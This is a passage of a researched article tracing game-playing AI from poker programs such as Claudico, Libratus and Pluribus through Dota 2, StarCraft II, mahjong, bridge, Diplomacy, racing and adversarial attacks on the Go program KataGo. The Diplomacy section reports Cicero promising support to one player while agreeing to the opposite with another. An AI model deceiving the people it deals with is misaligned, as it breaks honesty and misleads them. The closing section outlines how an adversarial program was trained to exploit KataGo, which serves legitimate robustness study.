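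Carnegie Mellon University, where Claudico was developed, called this a "statistical tie" in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015). Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's developers, wrote in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that it was a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. His description is fairer, because missing the 95% level doesn't show that the two sides were equal, and the best estimate of the humans' edge was nearly twice what professionals consider sizable. However, most of the lead came from one pair of players. The organisers dealt mirrored hands, so that Li and Kim held opposite cards against Claudico, as did Polk and Les. Li and Kim won 599,524 chips between them, and Polk and Les won 133,189.

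Claudico's most expensive weakness was its handling of unexpected bets. Like earlier programs based on abstraction, it had to round any bet to one of the few sizes it knew. If an opponent bet x times the pot, and the nearest sizes it knew were A and B, it chose A with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

Suppose an opponent bet 100 chips into a pot of 500 (x = 0.2), and Claudico's strategy covered only a check (A = 0) and a bet of a quarter of the pot (B = 0.25). The formula gives a one-in-six chance that Claudico would continue as if the opponent had checked.

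After such a mistake, Claudico used the wrong pot size in its later decisions. In one hand, Ganzfried writes, it had put in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but played as if it had put in about 7,000. It folded an ace and a four to a further raise. Calling needed a 25% chance of winning to be profitable, and Claudico's hand had about a 33% chance against its opponent's pair of nines. Polk went through the logs afterwards and agreed that the fold would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico used. He considered this error the program's biggest weakness, because opponents who know about it can choose bets that cause it.

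Claudico also chose some bluffs badly. When three of the shared cards are spades, a worthless hand that includes a spade makes a better bluff than one that doesn't, because the opponent is then less likely to have a flush. Claudico grouped worthless hands together and ignored this difference. It once bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700 with no spade in its hand. The developers removed the largest bets partway through the match, though Kim later told Ganzfried that those bets had been making money, according to the players' analysis.

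The players disagreed less about "limping", which means entering a hand by calling instead of raising. Claudico, whose name is Latin for "I limp", did it with nearly 10% of its hands. Les says in Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* that it limped with too many bad hands, which revealed when it was weak.

### How free bet sizes enlarge the game

Adding more bet sizes to the simplified game would have reduced the rounding errors but could not have removed them. In the no-limit game that Claudico played, the first raise can be to any whole number of chips from 200 to 20,000, which gives 19,801 possibilities. A reraise must add at least as much as the raise before it. Adding up the legal reraises for every first raise gives about 97 million ways to make two raises before any shared cards appear, compared with one in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size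 of each raise.

Three more betting rounds multiply these possibilities until there are too many decision points for a computer to visit each one. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm put the number at about 10¹⁶¹, compared with about 10¹³ in the limit game that Cepheus solved.

### Libratus's blueprint

Tuomas Sandholm and his doctoral student Noam Brown had built Claudico with Ganzfried. They designed its successor, Libratus, around three modules. Before the match, the first module computed a strategy, which they called the blueprint, for a simplified version of the game. It used a form of CFR that samples parts of the game in each iteration instead of covering all of it.

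The blueprint was most detailed in the first two betting rounds, where the game is small. It treated every hand there separately and included many bet sizes. In the third round it sorted 55 million possible combinations of cards into 2.5 million groups, and in the last it sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million, or about 1,900 per group. Brown and Sandholm also made the algorithm about three times faster by having it skip most of the actions that had already done very badly, which allowed a more detailed blueprint. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) puts the computation before the match at 15 million hours of processor time. Claudico had needed just over one million, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Claudico* (2015).

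Libratus's blueprint was too coarse in the later rounds to beat professionals. Against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer competition, the blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand. The complete program won by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand, so most of Libratus's advantage came from what it computed during play.

### Safe and nested subgame solving

When a hand reached the third betting round, or earlier if no further raises were possible, Libratus stopped following the blueprint and computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand (the subgame) without grouping any cards together. Claudico had done something similar in the last round, and Polk thought that was the best part of its play. But Claudico's method assumed that the opponent had been following Claudico's own precomputed strategy, and an opponent can exploit this by playing differently.

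In the coin game, Ann either sells her coin or lets Bob guess how it landed. Bob's best strategy is to guess tails three-quarters of the time. Suppose he tries to refine it once Ann has chosen to play. If he assumes that she is equally likely to play with heads as with tails, every guess looks equally good, and he may end up always guessing heads, which lets her make an average of 75 cents per game. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving.

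A safe method adds the condition that switching to a new strategy must not benefit the opponent, whatever the opponent holds. Under Bob's original strategy, playing is worth $0.50 to Ann with heads and −$0.50 with tails. If he now guesses tails with probability t, playing heads earns her 2t − 1 dollars and playing tails earns her 1 − 2t dollars. The first amount must not exceed $0.50, so t can be at most three-quarters, and the second must not exceed −$0.50, so t must be at least three-quarters. Bob must therefore guess tails with probability exactly three-quarters, which is the right answer.

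Libratus applied this condition to every hand its opponent might hold. It solved an enlarged subgame in which the opponent receives a random hand and chooses to play on or take a fixed payment equal to that hand's estimated value under the blueprint. If a new strategy made some hand worth more than its payment, the opponent would profit by playing on, so the calculation moves away from such strategies. Bob had nothing to gain in the coin game, but a poker blueprint is rough enough to be improved.

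Earlier safe methods used the highest value each hand could have, which guaranteed that the new strategy would be no more exploitable than the blueprint but made programs too cautious. Libratus used estimates instead. Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is within Δ of the correct value, the resulting strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that any change to those subgames could achieve.

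Libratus also relaxes the condition for hands that an opponent could hold only after making a mistake. A good player immediately folds a two and a seven of different suits, the worst starting hand. If playing it to a certain point costs an opponent $372 on average, Libratus can let that hand win back up to $372 in the subgame, and the opponent still gains nothing by having played it. This gives the program more freedom to defend against the hands it is likely to face.

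The same technique solved Claudico's rounding problem. When an opponent bet an amount missing from the subgame, Libratus added that exact bet and solved the rest of the hand again, with payoffs set so that the opponent could not gain from the unusual choice. It repeated this after every such bet, which is why the method is called nested subgame solving. In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually still rounded bets, but to one of many closely spaced sizes.

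Brown and Sandholm tested the techniques on smaller versions of hold'em, for which they could compute exploitability exactly. These results, in mbb/hand, come from games in which the players had only two bet sizes, so that rounding played no part:

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
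| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving was the best method in one game but made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable in another. In a separate test with bets that the blueprint did not include, exploitability was 1,465 mbb/hand with rounding and 119 mbb/hand with safe nested solving.

According to a note in the paper, Libratus used unsafe solving once in each hand, when it first reached the third betting round, because this worked well in practice and required less preparation. It used the safe method for the rest of the hand. The guarantee therefore covered only part of its play, and nobody has measured how exploitable the whole program was.

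### Repairs overnight

The third module added to the blueprint during the match. Each night it picked three bet sizes that the professionals had used often in the first betting round and that were far from any size in the blueprint. A supercomputer then computed how to respond to them, and Libratus added the responses that were ready by morning.

The players suspected that the program was studying their habits, and some thought it was playing differently against each of them. Sandholm told Engadget that the module looked for holes in Libratus's own strategy, not in theirs. The professionals' bets in effect determined which parts of that strategy it improved. A program that changes its play to exploit one opponent's mistakes usually creates new weaknesses, whereas a better response to an unusual bet helps against everyone.

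### The January 2017 match

Libratus played from 11 to 30 January 2017, again at the Rivers Casino. Its opponents were Kim and Les, who had played Claudico, and two other heads-up specialists, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. They played 120,000 hands. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and they split another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four.

As in 2015, the organisers dealt mirrored hands to reduce luck. Both sides started every hand with 200 big blinds, so a large loss did not affect the next hand. The match was also 50% longer than the one against Claudico.

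Libratus led from the start, but by the end of the sixth day the players had cut its lead to about $50,000 in chips. That night they decided to reraise with every hand, using a bet size they expected to give Libratus trouble. "We applied this crazy strategy we would never do online," Kim said. The strategy failed badly, though he and Les thought bad luck had contributed. After nine days and 49,240 hands, Libratus was $459,154 ahead, according to Spice and Allen's *Libratus builds substantial lead in Brains vs. AI competition*. It finished $1,766,250 ahead, having beaten each of the four players individually.

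Libratus won by an average of 147 mbb/hand over 120,000 hands. Luck would typically shift the result of a match that long by only about 40 mbb/hand. If the hands were independent, equally skilled players would produce a margin at least as large as Libratus's about once in 5,000 matches. This figure is approximate because both sides were changing their play. Libratus is therefore the first program with a strong claim to be superhuman at no-limit hold'em.

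The evidence that the program improved during the match is much weaker. Chou said that it got "better and better every day", and its margin did rise from 93 mbb/hand in the first nine days to 185 in the rest. But chance alone would often produce a difference of that size between two parts of a match. The players were also getting tired. Kim told Engadget near the end that he had played badly the day before and made big mistakes out of frustration. The players also lacked the statistical displays they used online, although the university gave them records of the hands to study every night. These handicaps may have increased the margin, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

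The size of Libratus's bets surprised the players most. Professionals usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus sometimes bet a tenth of the pot and sometimes 20 times the pot. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*, Kim estimates that it mixed 10 or 15 sizes where a human would use one or two, including some he had thought made no sense in those situations. He said that doing this correctly would be "way too complicated" for a person. Libratus also changed all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8% from one hand to the next, so the players kept facing new ones.

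Huge bets make sense in the simplified betting round described earlier, in which Ann's hand is either unbeatable or worthless. A pot-sized bet earned her an average of 0.75 of the pot. If she bets 20 times the pot, Bob should call only one time in 21, but those calls cost him so much that her average rises to about 0.98. To keep him from folding every time, almost half of her huge bets must be bluffs. Few people would bluff that often for 20 times the pot. Real hands also seldom divide so neatly into the best and the worst, so a player has to recognise when the tactic applies.

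### DeepStack

A month before the Libratus match began, a group from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague finished testing DeepStack, a program that worked without a full blueprint. Moravčík and colleagues published their results in Science in March 2017. DeepStack computed a new strategy every time it had to act, from the first betting round onwards, and used it only for that decision.

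To do this, DeepStack needed two lists, which it updated as play went on. One gave the probability that DeepStack would have reached the current point with each possible hand. The other gave a limit on what the opponent could expect to win with each hand, which served the same purpose as the payments in Libratus's enlarged subgame. DeepStack never had to round an opponent's bet, because each calculation started from the actual pot.

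Searching from the first betting round to the end of the hand would have taken far too long, so DeepStack looked only a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate the value of what followed. The value of a poker hand depends on what both players are likely to hold, so the network took as input the probabilities of each player's possible hands, the size of the pot and the shared cards. It then gave a separate value for every possible hand. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on 10 million random situations with four shared cards showing, which they had already solved. They then used it to help solve a million situations with three shared cards, on which they trained a second network. Considering only a few bet sizes at each step, DeepStack took less than five seconds per decision on one graphics card.

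The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries, who played 44,852 hands online against DeepStack in November and December 2016. DeepStack won 492 mbb/hand, or 486 after the researchers used AIVAT to remove some of the luck. Only 11 players completed the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat those 11 by an estimated 394 mbb/hand, with a statistically significant lead over ten of them.

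DeepStack's margin was more than three times Libratus's because its opponents were weaker, so it does not show that DeepStack was the stronger program. These professionals lost almost two-thirds as much as they would have by folding every hand. They had described themselves as professionals when they registered, and only the top three finishers won prizes, the largest being 5,000 Canadian dollars. Brown and Sandholm object that the players were not specialists in heads-up play. They also point out that DeepStack had never beaten the leading programs, which Libratus had. Because the players were not heads-up specialists, their losses do not establish that DeepStack was superhuman. DeepStack did show that a program can search in a large hidden-information game using learned values, much as AlphaGo did in Go.

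DeepStack also did well in a test without human opponents. The attack that had beaten earlier no-limit programs by thousands of mbb/hand lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mbb/hand, although a stronger attack might still beat it.

### Pluribus and six players

Most people play poker at a table of six or more. With that many players, CFR is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium strategy would not reliably protect its user, as the three-player game of heads or tails showed. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) therefore gave up the guarantee and aimed instead to beat elite professionals consistently.

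The program Pluribus began with a blueprint strategy learned by playing against copies of itself. It followed the blueprint only in the first betting round, and even then it searched for a new response if an opponent's bet was too unusual. From the second round on, it searched before every decision.

With up to six players, Pluribus could not search to the end of the hand as Libratus had. When information is hidden, stopping early can produce a strategy that opponents can easily exploit. For example, if a search in rock-paper-scissors assumes that the opponent will choose each option a third of the time, always choosing rock looks as good as anything else, although a real opponent would soon switch to paper. Pluribus's search therefore allowed each player to choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand, which were the blueprint and three versions of it that folded, called or raised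 more often. A strategy that was too predictable would do badly against at least one of these, so the search favoured balanced ones. Before each decision, Pluribus also computed a strategy for every hand it could hold, then used the action for the hand it had.

Computing Pluribus's blueprint strategy took eight days on a single 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, it used two processors and took about 20 seconds per hand.

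Brown and Sandholm ran two experiments and corrected the results of both with AIVAT. In the first, Pluribus played five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Over 10,000 hands in 12 days, it won 48 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25. They report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test, which counts only results in the program's favour. A two-sided test, which is usual for such matches, gives about 0.055, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

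In the second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus, which could not collude deliberately because they had no information about their opponents' identities. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias played 5,000 hands each and lost by an average of 32 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 15. Together, the two experiments make luck an unlikely explanation for Pluribus's wins, though the evidence is weaker than it was for Libratus.

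After the paper was finished, Linus Loeliger, whom many players considered the world's best at this form of poker, also played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Facebook (2019), which employed Brown, reports that he lost by 5 mbb/hand with a standard error of 10, so he may have been slightly worse or slightly better than Pluribus. The experiments support the claim that Pluribus was stronger than a typical elite professional, but not that it was stronger than all of them.

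Nobody has fully explained why it worked without a guarantee. It probably helps that most players fold early, so a hand often comes down to two people with opposed interests. Poker also gives players little opportunity to cooperate. Facebook acknowledges that existing self-play methods fail in some very simple games where players must coordinate.

### How solvers changed professional play

Brown and Sandholm kept the code of Libratus and Pluribus private because people play poker online for money. Professionals learned mainly from commercial "solvers" such as PioSOLVER, which went on sale in 2015. A solver computes a near-equilibrium strategy for one situation. The user enters the shared cards, the pot, a few bet sizes and the hands that each player might hold, and the solver lists how often to bet, call or fold with each hand. A user who misjudges which hands an opponent would hold gets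 a strategy for a different situation from the one they face.

Nobody can memorise such tables for every situation, so players study them for patterns. Very large bets, very small bets, and bluffs chosen because the player holds cards the opponent would need looked strange in 2015 but became ordinary in professional play. Mixing actions in the right proportions is harder to copy. Elias told Facebook that humans try to do the same thing as Pluribus, but most "just can't" do it randomly and consistently. Poker sites ban solvers during a hand because a player who consults one is no longer relying on skill.

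Early in its training, Pluribus tried limping (calling the big blind instead of raising), but it gradually abandoned the play except when in the small blind, which agrees with what most professionals believed. It was much more willing than they were to open a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous one, a play known as a "donk bet" because people associated it with bad players.

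Since 2019, developers have mostly tested new poker programs against other programs. The usual opponent is Slumbot, which won the 2018 computer competition and is free for anyone to play online. Brown and three colleagues described ReBeL, a Facebook program, in 2020. Like DeepStack, it used no blueprint. It trained its value network through self-play. ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/hand and Dong Kim by 165 mbb/hand (standard error 69) over 7,500 hands. GTO Wizard, a company that sells study tools to poker players, reports that its program beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands. That result makes the program a leading candidate for the strongest heads-up program of 2025 and 2026, but it has not played a long public match against top specialists, as Libratus did in Pittsburgh.

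## 2018 to 2023: Video games, mahjong, bridge, Diplomacy and racing

A poker program has several seconds to choose among a few bets. In a video game, players act continuously, choose from thousands of possible actions, and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers built programs for two such games, and others for mahjong, bridge, the negotiation game Diplomacy and two kinds of racing. Nearly all the contests had special conditions, which caused most of the arguments afterwards.

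### OpenAI Five at Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold to make it stronger. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a typical 45-minute match. Each time, it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions.

OpenAI Five used a neural network with about 159 million weights to turn the visible state of the game directly into an action, without searching ahead. Five copies of the network each controlled one hero. The network learned without human games, playing 80% of its training games against itself and the rest against older versions. According to OpenAI (2019), the researchers had expected to need new algorithms for such a long game, but they mainly needed far more computing power. The program played the equivalent of 45,000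 years of Dota 2 in ten months.

A win or a loss says little about any one of 20,000 decisions, so the researchers also rewarded useful events such as gathering resources. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the heroes shared these rewards. A hero that earned ρ, on a team whose average was ρ̄, received

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is a setting called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. If τ is 0.3, that hero receives 7.6 points and each teammate 0.6. If τ is 1, all five receive 2. A low value makes it easier to learn which of a hero's own actions paid off, so OpenAI began with 0.3 and gradually raised it to 1.

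The program also had to learn that an action could bring a reward many minutes later. OpenAI discounted distant rewards during training and gradually lengthened the time scale of the discount from one minute to 14. A reward five minutes away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one on the one-minute scale, and for 70% on the 14-minute scale.

The game's publisher kept changing the rules, and retraining from scratch each time would have cost too much. Instead, the researchers added new parts to the trained network more than twenty times, usually with the new connections set to zero so that its play did not change at first. They later trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game. It used about a fifth of the computing power and won over 98% of its games against Five, so the repeated changes had left Five weaker than it could have been.

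Five played a restricted version of the game. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but Five's matches used 17. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once, and wrote fixed rules for buying equipment. Five received the state of the game as data, so it took in everything visible at once, while a human has to click around the map. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds typical for people.

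The limit on heroes mattered most, because a team's choice of heroes can nearly decide a game. In a demonstration in August 2018, OpenAI let the audience choose Five's heroes. Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost.

Berner and colleagues list Five's main matches against strong teams:

| Date | Opponent | Five's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2–1 |
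| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| August 2018 | Two teams at The International, the world championship | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

The win over OG on 13 April 2019 was the first by a program over the world champions of an esport. Two equal teams would finish 2–0 half the time, so that match proves little on its own. The twelve straight wins from October onwards are much stronger evidence, since equal teams would produce such a sweep only about once in 2,000 twelve-game runs.

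From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against the program online. Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some right after the heroes were chosen. Without those games, Five still won 99%. Most of the opponents were ordinary players, so the losses are more informative than the percentage. Only 29 teams accounted for Five's 42 losses, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that two teams seemed to have worked out a strategy against it.

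There is therefore a good case that Five was superhuman at the 17-hero game, though it played only two games against the best team in the world. There is no such case for the full game. The blogger Irpan (2019) was impressed by the win over OG but found the small pool of heroes a bit disappointing. OpenAI had tried to expand the pool to 25, but with the added heroes Five reached only about the 95th percentile of players, and it was not improving fast enough to be ready for the match. In a later, more encouraging test, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but the test covered just the early stages of learning, when the program was still weak. OpenAI retired Five from competition that month, and it never played professionals with all the heroes.

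### AlphaStar at StarCraft II

StarCraft II usually has two players, who gather resources, build bases and armies, and send scouts to find out what the other is doing. Each plays one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games, but DeepMind found that this approach did not work for StarCraft. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of correct steps needed to build and use them well. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating people. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained the final version on 971,000 recorded games from the top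 22% of players. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. Later training penalised it for straying too far from human play and sometimes rewarded it for following an opening from a human game. In smaller test runs, an agent trained without any human data rated about 1,400 Elo points lower than one that used all these methods.

Training by self-play can also go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, without improving. StarCraft strategies can form similar cycles, so DeepMind trained a league of agents with different roles. The main agents were trained to beat every agent in the league, including older versions of themselves. Others, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter's strategy might be a crude trick that most opponents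 could stop, but the main agents then had to learn to stop it too.

The main agents played most often against the opponents that beat them most often. In the simplest version of the rule, the chance of meeting an old opponent is proportional to the share of games the agent loses to it. If an agent loses 5%, 30% and 80% of its games to three old opponents, it meets them in about 4%, 26% and 70% of these training games. If it met all opponents equally often, the agent could ignore a rare strategy that beat it nearly every time.

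In private matches in December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and, after another week of training, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the results the following January. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. Protoss was MaNa's usual race, but TLO specialised in Zerg. Each game was against a different agent from the league, so a weakness a player found in one game might not be there in the next.

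The matches led to an argument about AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, and concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that MaNa was fastest early in a game, when he was flicking between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where every action mattered. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and Korzekwa found none who clearly exceeded 450. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more for at least five seconds, with perfect accuracy.

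AlphaStar also had a better view of the map. It received information about every visible unit at once, while its opponents had to move a camera around. DeepMind trained a version that had to use a camera and found it almost as strong in games against other agents. But when MaNa played a prototype of that version live in January, he won by exploiting its poor handling of its units. The prototype had trained for only seven days, so its loss does not prove that the wider view had decided the earlier games. Korzekwa's evidence about speed is more convincing than DeepMind's averages. He thought AlphaStar probably won through speed, but warned that this was harder to establish than many critics believed.

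DeepMind accepted much of the criticism and changed the conditions. The new version used a camera and could play all three races. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's October announcement of the results, gives a limit of 22 actions in any five seconds, set in consultation with TLO. That is 264 a minute, but the game could count one of these actions as up to three, so comparisons with humans remained difficult. TLO thought the new version's control was excellent but not superhuman.

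In the summer of 2019 this version played anonymously on the game's European server. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players. The test was not perfectly blind, because after 50 games players noticed three accounts that had all played the same number of games. DeepMind then began switching accounts. The final version of AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*.

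Grandmaster rank is well short of superhuman. A rating above 99.8% of 90,000 players still leaves up to 180 people on one server rated higher. Opponents who don't know they are playing AlphaStar also can't prepare for it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well it would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program yet but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

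Some weak evidence points the other way. Fans on a StarCraft forum (youngjiddle, 2019) reported that AlphaStar had beaten Serral, one of the world's top players, 4–1 at a convention that November, but that he had been unable to use his own equipment or keyboard settings. Korzekwa (2020) dated superhuman StarCraft to 2018, but that date depends on the disputed matches against TLO and MaNa. DeepMind declared the StarCraft challenge complete in 2019 without a long match against a champion under the stricter limits.

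### Mahjong and bridge

Mahjong has more hidden information than poker, and fast reactions give no advantage. In the Japanese version, four players draw and discard tiles to complete a hand, and none can see the others' hands or the tiles still to be drawn. Microsoft's program Suphx learned the game from human play and then from self-play (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020, *Suphx*). Five neural networks made most of its decisions, and a fixed rule decided when to declare a win.

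Li and colleagues added three techniques to ordinary self-play. A game consists of several rounds and only the final total matters, so a player with a big lead may be right to give up a round rather than risk a large loss. Rewarding the program for each round's score would teach it the wrong strategy, so one technique used a separate network to estimate how much each round had contributed to the final result.

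For the second technique, they trained an "oracle" with access to every tile, including the opponents'. This information makes learning much faster because it makes it easier to distinguish bad discards from unlucky ones. They then gradually removed the extra information until the program could play without it. The third technique worked during play. As *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains, Suphx simulated many games at the start of a round and used them to adjust its strategy to its hand.

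Suphx played on Tenhou, the most popular mahjong site, where it reached 10 dan and rated above 99.99% of ranked players. It also did better than most top human players in "stable rank", an estimate of a player's long-run rank. This is good evidence of elite play, but some top players may have been better, and Suphx earned its rating in ordinary online games rather than in a match against the best players.

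*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that two later programs, NAGA and Tencent's LuckyJ, also reached 10 dan and that LuckyJ has beaten professionals. There is therefore stronger evidence that LuckyJ has surpassed human players than there is for the other programs, although a short match would be weak evidence, as in poker.

Bridge, unlike mahjong, is played in partnerships. Two pairs first bid for the right to name a contract, a promise to win a certain number of tricks. Players also use their bids to tell their partners about their cards, in a code that the opponents are entitled to understand. One player, the declarer, then tries to fulfil the contract, playing both their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up on the table.

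In March 2022, the French company NukkAI tested its bridge program NooK in Paris against eight world champions. NooK played only the declarer's part. According to Slashdot's *AI Beats Eight World Champions at Bridge*, the humans played 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, with no bidding, against a pair of the best existing bridge robots. NooK faced the same task, so the two sides competed on score without playing each other directly. Pocket reported scores of 6,147 for NooK and 5,238 for the humans.

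Most of the programs in this period relied on large neural networks trained by trial and error. NooK instead uses probabilistic inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules with probabilities attached. Brogan, in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, calls this a "white box" approach, meaning people can understand the program's reasoning more easily.

Noam Brown, who had helped build Libratus and Pluribus, objected to headlines about the result (Fortune, 2022). His main points were that NooK had skipped the bidding, which he called the hardest part, and that it had played with fixed robots, which are much easier to deal with than people who adapt. He was right on both. The result supports the claim that NooK could play a declarer's cards better than champions against those particular robots. It doesn't show that a program could beat champions at bridge,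 which Brown said was still an unsolved challenge.

### Cicero at Diplomacy

Diplomacy is mostly a game of negotiation. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Each turn they negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. An attack usually needs another player's support, but players are free to break their promises.

Self-play alone is a poor preparation for such a game. Copies of a program can settle on habits that work well among themselves but that human allies neither share nor understand. Meta's program Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented in Science, therefore joined a planner to a language model trained on human games. Each turn it worked roughly as follows:

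1. It predicted every player's likely moves from the board and from what they had written to it.
2. A planning algorithm looked for a move that would do well against those predictions, without straying far from how people play.
3. The language model received this plan, including the moves Cicero wanted the other player to make, and wrote messages to fit it.
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense or would damage Cicero's position.

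Cicero revised its predictions and plan when a reply arrived. Without the plan, a language model would have written plausible messages unrelated to its moves.

Meta entered Cicero in an anonymous league on webDiplomacy.net. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its opponents were online players of mixed ability rather than champions, so Cicero reached the level of a strong human player but not a superhuman level. The score also does not show how much the conversation helped, because good planning alone would win many games against weaker players.

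People later disagreed about whether Cicero was honest. Its developers had tied its messages to the moves it planned at the time, and they presented it as largely honest. But it kept replanning until the moves were due, so it could promise support, find a better move and break the promise. Critics cited a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then told England that it would help to defend that area. A change of plan doesn't easily explain that example, because the agreement with Germany came first. The example weakens the description of Cicero as honest but not its results, since lying is legal in Diplomacy and human players do it constantly.

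### Gran Turismo Sophy and the Swift drone

Racing has little hidden information and no negotiation. Drivers win mainly by controlling the car precisely at its limits, which depends mostly on steadiness and quick reactions, both strengths of machines. Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy learned to drive in the racing game Gran Turismo through trial and error. In July 2021 a team of four Sophy cars lost 86–70 to four of the world's best players. After further training, it won the October rematch 104–52. Sophy received exact data about the track and the other cars, while its opponents had to judge distances from a screen.

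Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, raced against three human champions in the physical world and won 15 of 25 races, according to Digital Trends' *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game*. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained it to estimate its speed and position using only its own sensors. According to the University of Zurich, Swift and the champions raced in June 2022 inside a hangar near the city, on a course built specially for them.

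Equal racers would produce a result at least that uneven about 42% of the time, so the wins alone do not show that Swift was better. Its speed is stronger evidence, since its fastest lap beat the best human lap by half a second. But NEDO, a Japanese research agency, notes that the human pilots adapted better when conditions changed, and that Swift could not cope if, for example, the room was too bright. In a comment published with the study and summarised in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, the roboticist Guido de Croon said that to win anywhere, a drone would have to handle wind, changing light and gates that are harder to see, among other things. A drone from de Croon's university, Delft, came closer to this in April 2025, when it beat three former champions in Abu Dhabi on a track designed by the event's organisers.

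## 2022 to 2026: Weak spots in Go programs, and a handicap match

### KataGo

After DeepMind retired AlphaGo, an open-source program called KataGo became the standard. David Wu, an American researcher, wrote it and released it in 2019. KataGo learns from self-play and tree search much as AlphaZero did, but Wu greatly reduced the computing power that training requires. During training, for example, the network also predicts the opponent's next move and which player will own each point at the end, so it learns from more than the result of each game. Wu also brought back some of the hand-made inputs that AlphaGo Zero had dropped, such as a marker for ladders.

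KataGo needed the equivalent of 513 days of training on a single V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to beat the open programs Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. By 2022 KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100 days. Korean professionals now practise with KataGo more than with any other program.

### How to beat KataGo without playing well

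*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that Wang, Gleave and colleagues built solely to beat KataGo. The program started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves because it was meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The attacker's search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaGo's search had used its own network to predict its opponent's. The researchers only had to run KataGo on positions of their choice, without seeing its weights. An attacker that loses every game learns little, so they first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. When it won often enough, they moved it on to later versions, and then let KataGo search more.

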